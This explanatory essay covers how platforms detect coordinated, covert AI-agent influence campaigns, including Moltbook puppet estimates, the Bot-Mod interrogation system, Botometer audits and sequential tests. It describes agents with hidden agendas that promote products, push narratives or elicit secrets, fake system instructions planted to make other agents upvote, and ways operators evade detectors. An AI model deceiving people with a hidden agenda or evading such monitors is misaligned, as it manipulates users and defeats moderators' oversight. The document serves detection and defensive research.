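Astroturfing is a centrally run campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. To learn how it differs from a real movement, researchers need accounts that they know belonged to such a campaign. South Korea's intelligence service ran a covert campaign on Twitter during the 2012 presidential election, and court proceedings later made a list of the campaign's accounts public. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2020) found that traces of coordination distinguished these accounts from regular users better than the single-account features that bot detectors rely on.

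The explanation comes from economics. The organisers want messages that seem spontaneous, but the people they hire want to get through the working day with little effort, so they reuse texts and post the same thing from several accounts. Volunteers in a grassroots campaign care about the cause, join at different times and fit the campaign around the rest of their lives.

In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022), the same group tested the idea on all the campaigns in Twitter's public archive. On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts had posted or retweeted the same messages as other accounts in the campaign at about the same time. Such behaviour was negligible among the regular users in the comparison. This is good evidence that campaigns run by people leave similar traces in different countries, but weaker evidence that the traces distinguish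 hired staff from well-organised activists, who also share texts and agree on when to post.

Traces left by bored staff will probably fade when agents replace them, since a language model doesn't get bored. Other differences between astroturfing and grassroots campaigns may last longer. A grassroots campaign usually has a public past, with founders, early arguments and people who left. Its members can normally say how they heard of it. An astroturfing campaign has to hide who runs it, so its accounts may all change the subject on the same day without publicly discussing why. But sincere activists who coordinate in a small private chat would look the same from outside.

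### Coordination among agents with a shared goal

Agents can coordinate without anyone directing them hour by hour. In the 2025 study *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues simulated influence campaigns with some agents playing campaign members and others ordinary users. In the simplest version, the campaign agents shared only a goal. In the second, they also knew which other agents shared it, and in the third, they discussed strategy and voted on it.

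As the campaigns became more organised, the agents promoted each other's posts closer together in time and wrote more similar messages. The agents coordinated almost as much when they knew who their teammates were as when they discussed and voted.

Close coordination therefore doesn't show that somebody is steering the accounts while they post. The simulated agents still had a common operator in one sense, because the researchers gave them all the same goal at the start. On a real network, separate owners could give their agents the same goal, for example because they all hold the same cryptocurrency. If those agents recognised one another as allies, they might coordinate just as closely without a common operator. The study doesn't test that case, but nothing in its design suggests that the behaviour would differ.

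### Counts of coordinated agents on Moltbook

Published estimates of the share of Moltbook agents that are coordinated range from about one in seven to two in three, largely because the researchers defined coordination differently.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, examined the platform's first nine days and found at least one of four signals in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%). The signals were identical text under different names, activity in the same ten-minute windows, names that differ only in a number, and replies to the agent's own posts. An agent can reply to itself without a partner, and 1,183 agents did. Without that signal, the share would be between 9.4% and 13.7%, depending on how many of those agents also showed another one.

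Some signals are clearer evidence of common control than others. One set of 141 accounts, each named "coalition_node_" followed by a number, is hard to explain without a single operator or registration script. The largest set of identical posts is less clear. It consists of 2,411 copies of a command to create units of a cryptocurrency called CLAW, posted under 136 account names. The command has to be identical to work, so if anyone could create the coins, 136 separate speculators following public instructions would have produced the same posts.

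Similar timing can also be misleading. The closest pair of agents was active together in 61 of 64 windows, but 64 windows add up to less than eleven hours. Two unrelated agents that both posted without a break on the same day would overlap almost as much. Only 160 pairs shared more than half of their windows, far fewer than strict four-hour schedules would produce by chance, so most agents probably posted irregularly.

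The highest estimate comes from *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents form groups. The researchers wanted to remove "puppet" accounts from their data, which covered 174,458 agents from January to March. They classed an agent as a puppet if it met any of four rules, and 115,232 agents (66.1%) did.

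| Rule | Agents flagged | Can one account meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 847 posts in three months | 410 | Yes |
| At least three posts in a row, less than a second apart | 98,504 | Yes |
| Nearly identical posts, from one agent or several | 80,960 | Yes |
| More than ten agents in one thread within five seconds | 27 | No |

The 66.1% mainly measures crude automation, because only the last rule always requires several accounts, and that rule flagged 27 agents. An automated weather service that posts three forecasts at once would count as a puppet under the second rule, and probably under the third. When Lu and colleagues required two signals, the share fell to 37.0%, but a single account that posts rapidly and repeats itself would still be flagged.

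The researchers inspected 200 of the flagged accounts and judged that 94% were puppets. They had no independent list of puppets to compare with, so the inspection can't show that the accounts shared owners. They call their figure a lower bound because the text rule misses paraphrases, but as an estimate of common control it could be too high or too low.

*The Moltbook Illusion* attributes 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those it analyzed, to four accounts that probably had one operator. Their share of all comments was probably smaller, since the study's full collection covers only 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments posted in two weeks. Data from Zhang and colleagues support the broad picture, as the same four accounts were the most active agents and posted 28% of the comments collected.

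The evidence for a single operator is mostly timing. Of the four accounts' dated comments, 99.8% appeared on 5 February. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. However, the four accounts together averaged 82 comments a minute that day. At that rate, two unrelated spam programs working through the same new posts would often comment within seconds of each other. The paper does not estimate how short the gaps would be by chance.

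Comparing the texts didn't show whether the accounts shared an operator. Comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar to each other as comments from the same account, and the group's comments were more varied than usual. According to the paper, this could mean that there were several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts.

Three of the four accounts also appear in Zhang and colleagues' table of top-scoring posts. Their posts urged agents to awaken or become autonomous, and scored between 585,886 and 730,708. The archive contains only 27,269 agents, so somebody probably inflated the votes. The shared theme and similar scores make one operator more likely, and this evidence is separate from the timing of the comments. However, the theme was popular on Moltbook, and anyone could have manipulated the votes.

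A smaller case has better evidence. *When Agents Talk*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), describes two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, that published 7,179 posts on 31 January, 4,999 of them in a single minute. Both posted the same slogan about trading upvotes, then switched to fake system instructions meant to make other agents upvote and follow them. 10a Labs concludes that one operator probably controlled both. The similar names, the unusual text and the shared change of method all support this conclusion, and a copycat would have had to copy the first account very quickly.

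None of these studies used ownership records, which would have given a very different answer. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts operated its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Common control was therefore normal on Moltbook, which let one person register hundreds of agents. Proof that two agents had the same owner would have been weak evidence that they were deceiving anyone.

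### Who directed a single post

An investigator may also want to know whether an operator dictated a particular post or let the agent decide what to write. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that a single post can't show this. For any post an agent might write on its own, a private instruction from the operator could have produced the same text, in the same community, at the same time, so the post, its timing and the reactions to it aren't enough to tell which happened.

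The researchers state this as a conjecture and support it with that argument. The argument rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that both origins are equally likely for every post. They allow one exception. If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, the response is more likely to be the agent's own. A slow response is no evidence either way. Posts also sometimes leak details of the setup. A search for simple text patterns found possible private information, such as credentials or the operator's identity, in 26.8% of the posts.

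The same argument applies to hidden agendas, since an agent with no agenda and one told to earn trust before mentioning a brand could write the same friendly answer about waterproofing.

*The Moltbook Illusion* uses the timing of an account's posts to look for human influence. It divides the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. This ratio should be low for an agent that wakes on a schedule and high for one whose owner prompts it at irregular times. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which the paper treats as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which it treats as a sign of human influence.

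The main test of this measure was the 44-hour shutdown after the security breach. Owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, which the paper takes as confirmation that people were behind them. But the paper also attributes a rise in regular accounts after the restart to scheduled agents returning before people did. The two explanations conflict, so the shutdown gives the measure less support than the paper claims. Also, an owner who prompts an agent by hand may not be trying to hide it.

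### Questioning the agent

On a network of agents, a moderator can also ask an account what it is doing. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, built a system called Bot-Mod that puts up to three questions to an agent about one of its posts or comments. It then estimates which of five intents best explains the answers. The list of intents came from the same team's annotation of Moltbook histories:

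- **Organic contribution:** taking part in the discussion for its own sake. This is the only intent that counts as benign.
- **Subtle promotion:** steering readers toward a product or service while seeming neutral.
- **Narrative pushing:** advancing a political or ideological position while sounding even-handed.
- **Elicitation:** getting others to reveal secrets or perform actions, as if the request were routine.
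- **Spam:** posting irrelevant or repeated material while sounding helpful.

Bot-Mod starts from the post alone. A moderator model, Qwen3-8B in the main tests, reads the post and the name of the community and has to name the most likely intent. The system takes the probability m(t) that the model gives to each label t and turns it into a starting estimate, or prior:

P₀(t) ∝ m(t)^(1/T)

The sign ∝ means that the system rescales the results to add up to 1. The researchers chose T = 7.86 because it made the estimates fit their training examples best. Such a high value flattens the probabilities considerably, so the model's original probabilities were evidently far too extreme. If the model gives one label 99 times the probability of another, the prior makes it only 1.8 times as likely. The system also mixes in a small equal share for every intent, so that none starts at zero.

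The system questions the agent using three techniques from investigative interviewing. It asks about something the agent is unlikely to have prepared for, such as how the agent chose where to post and what it did next. It asks for details that a moderator could check, such as the links the agent has shared and the threads where it shared them. Finally, it confidently claims that the agent is there to serve some outside goal and invites the agent to correct the claim. Each question has four versions, and the system picks one at random.

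Bot-Mod doesn't ask the moderator model whether an answer sounds honest. It gives the model five different roles, one for each intent, and measures how probable the agent's exact answer would be in each role. It then updates the estimate:

Pₖ(t) ∝ Pₖ₋₁(t) × exp(β × (ℓₖ(t) − μ(t)))

Here k is the question number, and ℓₖ(t) is the average log-probability of each token of the answer when the model plays an agent with intent t. μ(t) is the usual value of that average for this role and type of question, which the researchers estimated by pairing answers with posts by other agents. Subtracting μ(t) corrects for roles that make almost any answer more probable. The constant β is 15.4, so an answer counts for as much as about 15 independent tokens, even if it is 200 tokens long.

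Suppose an agent in a coding submolt asks how others store their deployment keys, and Bot-Mod asks how it came to write the post. The numbers in this table are invented, apart from β:

| Intent | Prior | ℓ − μ | Multiplier | After one answer | After three similar answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Subtle promotion | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
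| Narrative pushing | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Elicitation | 0.15 | 0.06 | 2.52 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Spam | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

When the model was given the role of an agent seeking secrets, each token of the answer was on average about 6% more probable than usual, which gives a multiplier of exp(15.4 × 0.06), or 2.52. Multiplying each intent's prior by its multiplier and rescaling raises the probability of elicitation from 15% to 34%. The combined probability of the four malicious intents rises from 50% to 67% after this answer and reaches 93% after three such answers.

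Bot-Mod stops early if the probability of either benign or malicious intent reaches 98%. Otherwise it asks all three questions and flags the agent if the probability of malicious intent is at least 50%. It would therefore flag this agent as malicious and label its intent as elicitation.

### Results on MOLT-INTENT

To test the system, the researchers built a dataset called MOLT-INTENT. GPT-5 wrote instructions for invented agents, some with a hidden aim that suited a particular Moltbook community. GPT-5.1 checked that the instructions matched the intended aim. Three small models with seven or eight billion parameters then followed the instructions, wrote posts and comments, and answered the questions.

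In the table, familiar communities are the seven that also supplied the training examples, and new communities are six others, including those for art and politics. The composite F1 weights the F1 for telling malicious agents from benign ones at 0.7 and the F1 for naming the right intent at 0.3.

| Measure | Familiar communities | New communities |
|---|---|---|
| Composite F1, post or comment only | 0.610 | 0.604 |
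| Composite F1, with questions | 0.736 | 0.684 |
| Recall, with questions | 67% | 58% |
| False-positive rate, post or comment only | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| False-positive rate, with questions | 9.1% | 7.0% |

The questions helped, more for comments than for posts, probably because comments are shorter and reveal less. They increased false positives in familiar communities but reduced them in new ones. The questions about the agent's process and the claim about its goal produced most of the gain. Leaving out the request for checkable details made almost no difference, but Bot-Mod scores only the wording of the answer and doesn't follow the links. A moderator who followed them might learn more from that request.

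Al-Lawati and colleagues also had the moderator model read the same questions and answers and name the intent directly. This gave composite F1 scores of 0.655 and 0.661, with false-positive rates of 14.0% and 15.4%. In new communities, this simpler method had a higher F1 for separating malicious agents from benign ones, and the main advantage of Bot-Mod's scoring was that it flagged fewer benign agents. Telling malicious agents in advance to behave harmlessly under questioning did not help them avoid detection.

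That advantage depends heavily on the moderator model. The false-positive rate rose to between 24% and 27% when Llama-3.1-8B was the moderator, and to between 35% and 40% with Mistral-7B. Comparing only composite F1 would miss this problem, since Mistral scored 0.738 in familiar communities, slightly above the main result. F1 stayed high despite the false positives because about 44% of the test items came from malicious agents, far more than in an ordinary community.

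The system also detected malicious agents in simulated LinkedIn conversations, where a fake recruiter or journalist tries to extract information. Its F1 score was 0.867, compared with 0.795 for the best alternative. It used the same constants as in the earlier tests, which suggests that it learned more than patterns specific to the original dataset.

However, these agents are all invented, and each has a short set of instructions and always answers. A real operator could use a much more capable model, tell the agent to ignore moderators, or answer the questions in the agent's place. On a forum for people, many honest members would also refuse to answer such questions.

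Bot-Mod is given only one post or comment, although a moderator would usually question an account because of its history. An investigator could add the result to the other evidence. At the rates for familiar communities, a flag multiplies the odds of malicious intent by 67/9.1, or about 7, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 33/91, or about 0.36. If the odds were even before questioning, a flag would raise the probability of malicious intent to 88%, and the absence of one would lower it only to 27%.

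These multipliers don't accumulate across a group. If forty agents run on the same model and template, they will give similar answers. A mistake about one is then likely to be a mistake about all of them, so forty flags could provide little more evidence than one.

### Evidence for similarity, common control and intent

Investigators need different evidence to show that accounts behave alike, that somebody controls them all, and that they serve a hidden aim. The table gives a judgement about each kind of evidence, assuming investigators have already allowed for chance.

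| Evidence | Similarity | Common control | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text, links or timing | Strong | Weak, because fans and shared models produce it too | None |
| Habits that new agents with the same model and public file don't show | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Login or ownership records | None | Strong, except where people share a device | None |
| Answers to questions | Weak | Weak | Moderate at best |
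| The operator's instructions | Strong if several accounts use them | Strong if one customer issued them | Strong |

Moderators enforcing a rule against fake networks should look for ownership records first. To enforce a rule against asking for secrets, they can act on the posts alone, without knowing who runs the account.

Outside investigators rarely have login records or the agents' instructions, so they usually have to combine several weaker signs. This helps only if one sign could have appeared without the others. Matching hours and matching silences may both come from a shared time zone. Making the same false claim about the boots and opening the accounts on the same day have no such common cause, so together they are much better evidence of one operator. They don't show why the operator wants people to buy the boots, or whether the operator is the manufacturer, a shop or a rival trying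 to get the manufacturer banned.

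## Setting thresholds, testing the detector and deciding when to act

An investigator can weigh the evidence about each of twenty suspicious accounts by hand, but a platform with a million accounts needs a detector to choose which ones to examine. The platform also has to decide how much evidence to require before it limits or removes an account, based on how rare agents are and how much harm a mistake would do.

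### Precision among a million accounts

Suppose 1,000 of the platform's one million accounts are agents with a hidden agenda. The platform flags any account with at least ten flagged posts out of 50. If posts are independent, this rule has a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%. It would catch 960 of the agents but wrongly flag about 25,000 other accounts, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are agents, would be about 3.7%.

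A base rate this low is plausible on a large platform. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) assumes that accounts in information operations are a very small fraction of all users.

A second check can greatly improve precision. Suppose the platform tests the flagged accounts for coordination, and this test catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, 768 agents and about 250 innocent accounts remain flagged, and precision rises to 75%. But the platform now misses 232 agents instead of 40.

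The gain mostly disappears if both checks make the same mistakes. Suppose the second check is another AI-text detector that reads the same 50 posts. Both would probably flag a member who has a language model correct her English. If the second detector also flags 20% of the innocent accounts that the first one flagged, about 5,000 of them remain and precision is only 13%. Login records or shared links are better second checks, because they don't depend on how somebody writes.

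### What audits of Botometer found

Many social scientists used Botometer, the Twitter bot detector, without doing this calculation. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested its third version on 4,134 accounts and collected their scores daily for three months in 2019. Most of the accounts should have been easy to classify. They included American and German politicians and bots that usually described themselves as bots.

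Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that Botometer's AUC was 0.85 over all the accounts. They then resampled the data so that 15% of the accounts were bots, to match an earlier estimate for Twitter. At a threshold of 0.76, which a published study had used, precision was 59% and recall about 20%. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be below 1% if only 1 in 1,000 accounts were a bot.

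The scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27.2% of the accounts in one set of mostly self-declared bots scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. A researcher who collected scores on a single day could therefore classify some accounts differently from one who collected them a week later.

In a later and much harsher audit, *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) repeated a study that had classed 9.9% of the followers of German political parties as bots. Using the same threshold 20 months later, they got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and found no social bots, which they define as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. That result is compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts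 being bots, and an outsider could miss a well-disguised one, but precision was clearly very low.

Gallwitz and Kreil also found in April 2018 that Botometer misclassified 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter at the common threshold of 0.5. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4%. They suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. *Social Bots* (2023) lists Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's politicians and bots among Botometer's training data too, so a later version's accuracy on those accounts would reveal little about its accuracy on accounts it wasn't trained on.

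*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) cites an independent test in which Botometer's second version was over 90% accurate on most sets of known bots, though it did worse on unfamiliar types. This more favourable result is consistent with the audits, because a detector can catch most known bots and still wrongly flag many people as bots.

Low precision also makes it hard to estimate how many bots there are. In the million-account example, the detector flags 2.59% of accounts. A researcher who knows that the false-positive rate is exactly 2.5% can correct for it and find the true share of bots, 0.1%. But if the false-positive rate is really 2.4%, the same number of flags means that 0.2% of accounts are bots.

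### Wald's sequential test

A platform can reduce mistakes by waiting for more posts, but the agent stays active in the meantime. An account that posts four times a day needs almost two weeks to write 50 posts. On Moltbook, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 98.3% of bursts of coordinated activity around posts lasted less than a day.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios and compares it with two lines after each post:

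flag the account if the total reaches log((1 − β)/α)

clear the account if the total falls to log(β/(1 − α))

Here α is the false-positive rate the platform will accept, and β is the share of agents it is willing to miss. If it chooses 0.1% and 5%, the lines are at 6.86 and −2.99. With the classifier that flags 30% of an agent's posts and 10% of an ordinary member's, a flagged post adds 1.10 and any other post subtracts 0.25. Seven flagged posts in a row are enough to flag a new account, and twelve unflagged ones to clear it.

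An agent's total rises by an average of 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.154 per post. About 95% of agents end at the upper line and 5% at the lower one, so their average final total is 0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 2.99, or 6.36. Dividing 6.36 by 0.154 gives an average of about 41 posts to reach a decision on an agent. The same method gives about 26 for an ordinary member. Both figures are slightly low, because the total usually overshoots the line. A test with a fixed number of posts would need about 80 for the same error rates. On the million-account platform, Wald's test would flag 950 agents and about 1,000 innocent accounts, a precision of 49%.

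Those figures again assume that posts are independent. The running total tends to rise for anyone whose posts the classifier flags more than 18.6% of the time. If flag rates vary enough among ordinary members to give a correlation of 0.1 between posts by the same member, as in the earlier example, about one member in six is above that rate. The more these members post, the more likely the test is to flag them wrongly. The platform should therefore set the upper line by running the test on the full histories of members it knows to be honest.

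Clearing an account permanently would also be a mistake, because an agent could behave well for twelve posts and then start promoting its agenda. The platform can restart the test each time it clears an account, but every restart adds another 0.1% risk of a false flag. A member with 2,600 posts would go through about 100 tests and have a 10% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, trained a detector to decide when to act. After each post, it waits, flags the account or lets it pass. In training, it gained one point for a correct decision and lost one for a false alarm, two for a missed agent and a small amount for waiting. Against simulated agents, it flagged the ones it caught after only about five decisions on average. But it also wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary accounts,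 which would be almost 100,000 on a platform of a million accounts.

### New accounts, replacements and thinly spread agendas

Five flagged posts add up to only 5.5, which is below the threshold for Wald's test, so an operator can avoid triggering it by discarding every account after five posts. A platform can instead restrict what all new accounts may do, for example by holding their links for approval during the first week. This accuses nobody, but it inconveniences honest newcomers and doesn't stop an operator who buys old accounts.

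If a new account seems to replace one that the platform removed, the investigator can start from higher odds. Suppose shared login records and a link to the same obscure shop suggest an even chance that the operator is the same. Three flagged posts then raise the probability to 96%. For an unknown account on the million-account platform, the same three posts raise it to less than 3%. To support the even chance, the investigator needs to compare the account with unrelated new accounts.

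When an agenda is spread over many accounts, the investigator can pool their posts. Forty agents with five posts each would have about 60 flagged posts among 200, while forty ordinary members would have about 20. This comparison is fair only if the investigator chose the group without looking at the flags. Otherwise, the group may consist of ordinary members whose posts happened to be flagged. The pooled count is evidence about the group as a whole. If four of the forty accounts belonged to innocent fans, the count would still average 56, so removing an account also requires evidence about that account.

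Comparing what accounts write about can reveal a group even when the wording varies. *TeleTwin* (2026) planted campaigns of ten Telegram channels among up to 195 real ones. When the channels paraphrased their messages and posted at different times, detectors based on identical text or synchronised posting did no better than chance. A detector that compared meanings still ranked the ten channels highest. However, each channel posted the campaign's narrative four times a day, so they were much easier to detect than an agent that mentions boots once a month.

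### Testing on new campaigns and later periods

A platform has to measure its detector's error rates, and an easy test can make them look much lower than they are. Researchers often assign accounts at random to a training set and a test set. If 80% of accounts go into training, a campaign with forty agents will almost certainly have some in each set. If the campaign promotes a pair of boots, the detector can learn the name of the boots from the agents in the training set and use it to recognise the others. That detector would fail on the same operator's next campaign if the new client sold tents.

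A more honest test follows four rules:

- Train on an earlier period and test on a later one.
- Keep some communities entirely out of training.
- Keep whole campaigns out of training, and put all accounts that may share an operator on the same side.
- Report precision at the base rate expected in real use.

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend splitting the Moltbook data into training and test sets by time and community, although they did not build a detector to measure how much this changes the results. Keeping each user's posts in one set is only a partial solution. Trokhymovych and colleagues did this, but both of their sets contained the same channels and text from the same two language models. Their detectors scored much lower on single messages from the fox8 botnet than on their own test set.

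Tian and Rizoiu directly measured how well detectors work on campaigns they weren't trained on. They used 20 of Twitter's archived influence campaigns from 2018 to 2021 and matched the accounts with ordinary ones by topic and activity. They trained detectors on some campaigns and tested them on later campaigns by the same state actors and on campaigns by state actors absent from training. The table gives F1 averaged over the two classes, with equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

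| Detector | Same operators and period | Same operators, later | New operators | New operators, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, account behaviour | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| BERT, text of posts | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Merged coordination network | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IOHunter, network and text | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Tian and Rizoiu's detector | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

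The detectors score within nine points of each other on familiar campaigns. On new operators, the language model that reads posts does little better than guessing, while the scores of the two detectors that compare accounts drop much less. This is good evidence that links between accounts carry over to new campaigns better than wording does. Whether Tian and Rizoiu's detector is the best is less certain, because its lead over IOHunter is small and they ran the comparison themselves. All the campaigns also predate ChatGPT.

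The time gap between training and test data also matters. A version trained only on archived campaigns scored 0.74 on 2021 data when its training data ran through 2020, but 0.55 when the 2020 data was left out. Hays and colleagues found a similar result with older bot datasets. They left each of ten datasets out of training in turn, and balanced accuracy on the omitted dataset was 0.62 or less in seven cases.

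Even the better-scoring detectors can have low precision at a realistic base rate. With its threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, Tian and Rizoiu's detector found 73% of the accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. If 1 in 1,000 accounts were linked to the GRU, only about 0.7% of the accounts it flagged would have that link.

A small test set can't confirm a very low false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of 500 innocent accounts, its true rate could be as high as 0.6%, which would mean about 6,000 false flags on a platform with a million accounts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs to test about 3,000 innocent accounts and get no false flags. The accounts should also be real. In *TeleTwin*, simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones, so they are a poor guide to how often a detector would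 flag real channels by mistake.

### Choosing a response

The right threshold depends on what the platform does next. Let P be the probability that an account is guilty, F the harm of acting against an innocent account, and M the harm of leaving an agent alone. Acting does an expected harm of (1 − P)F and waiting does PM, so the platform should act when

P > F/(F + M)

The harms in this table are invented, and a platform would have to choose its own.

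| Response | F compared with M | P must exceed | Evidence that could be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the account | 1/30 | 3% | One automated flag |
| Human review | 1/9 | 10% | A flag and a second, independent sign |
| Asking for verification | 1/2 | 33% | Two independent checks |
| Reducing its reach | 1 | 50% | Two independent checks, both strong |
| Removal | 19 | 95% | Independent checks confirmed by a reviewer, or posts that break a rule by themselves |

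In the million-account example, a single flag has a 3.7% chance of being correct, which is enough only to justify watching the account. The rewards that Tian and Rizoiu used in training are equivalent to a threshold of 40%, which may be reasonable for asking an account to verify itself but is far too low for removing it.

Human review works much better on a short list. At five minutes per account, one person would need more than a year to check the 25,935 accounts from the first detector, but only about two weeks for the 1,018 that fail both independent checks. If reviewers confirm 90% of the agents and wrongly confirm 5% of the innocent accounts, precision after review would be 41% for the long list and 98% for the short one. Reviewers should read the posts before they see the score, so that it doesn't influence their judgement.

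Trokhymovych and colleagues write that nobody should use their models for automated bans and that a person should review any punishment. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly treat coordination as a reason for people to examine an account.

Reducing an account's reach is easy to undo, but it is often done secretly, as it reportedly was for the Zurich accounts that Reddit hid. Secrecy makes it harder for operators to learn how to avoid detection, but innocent members can't object to a penalty they don't know about.

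Verifying an account by phone number or identity document shows that a person is behind it, but not who writes its posts or who pays for them. The hiker paid to praise boots would pass. Requiring verification also puts off members with good reasons to stay anonymous. On Moltbook, a verified agent is one that a human has claimed through an X account. Mukherjee and colleagues don't treat unclaimed agents as suspicious, since both claimed and unclaimed agents can coordinate.

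### Explaining decisions and hearing appeals

In the EU, the Digital Services Act limits how secretive platforms can be. A service that hosts users' posts must give a user reasons when it removes a post, ranks it lower or suspends the account for breaking the law or the service's terms. It must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can contest the decision. The Act makes an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume. This may cover crude spam, but would be harder to apply to an agent that discusses politics or rarely mentions a product.

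Platforms not run by small companies must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the responses, so software can't decide complaints alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified independent dispute body.

An innocent member can't respond to a score of 0.93 alone, but if the platform shows her the six posts that seem to promote a wallet and states the suspected agenda, she can explain that she bought one and liked it. But detailed reasons also help operators evade detection. An operator who learns that matching delays exposed a group will vary them. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the posts and the rule but not the exact threshold. The platform should also save the posts, the score and the detector version at the time of the decision, because Botometer's history shows how much scores can change.

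Successful appeals are a poor measure of the false-positive rate. Many innocent members leave without appealing, while an operator can have a language model write an appeal for every agent. A platform gets a better estimate by having people recheck a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody contested.

### The privacy cost of reading whole histories

Combining harmless posts to find a hidden agenda also reveals things that honest members never meant to disclose. Posts that reveal little on their own, such as a question about knee pain, a remark about a church and a complaint about a local bus, can together reveal somebody's health, religion and neighbourhood. The Zurich team profiled Reddit users in much the same way.

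Some people argue that profiling members does little harm because their posts are public, and that members have more to fear from undisclosed manipulation. Others reply that people who post in separate communities haven't agreed to have their posts combined into one profile. A third group accepts profiling if it is proportionate to the suspicion.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is closest to the third position. Public posts can still be personal data, so whoever collects them needs a legal basis and should collect no more than the purpose requires. Data that reveal political opinions, religion or health have extra protection, which matters for a detector that scores political stance. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Whether losing an account is that serious depends on what the person used it for.

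Researchers have to balance privacy against the need for others to check their work. Gallwitz and Kreil published the names of the accounts they inspected and complained that bot researchers rarely share such lists. Trokhymovych and colleagues replaced usernames with random identifiers and withheld their data to protect users' privacy. Publishing names lets outsiders find false positives, but it leaves innocent people on a public list of suspected bots. Giving the list to independent auditors under a confidentiality agreement would avoid most of that harm.

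A platform can expose fewer innocent people's histories by collecting them in stages. It could score posts within one community first, and read an account's posts elsewhere only after two independent checks flag the account. In the million-account example, this would expose the wider histories of about 250 innocent people instead of 999,000. But it would miss an agent that recommends the boots only once in each of thirty communities, because that pattern is visible only across all thirty posts.
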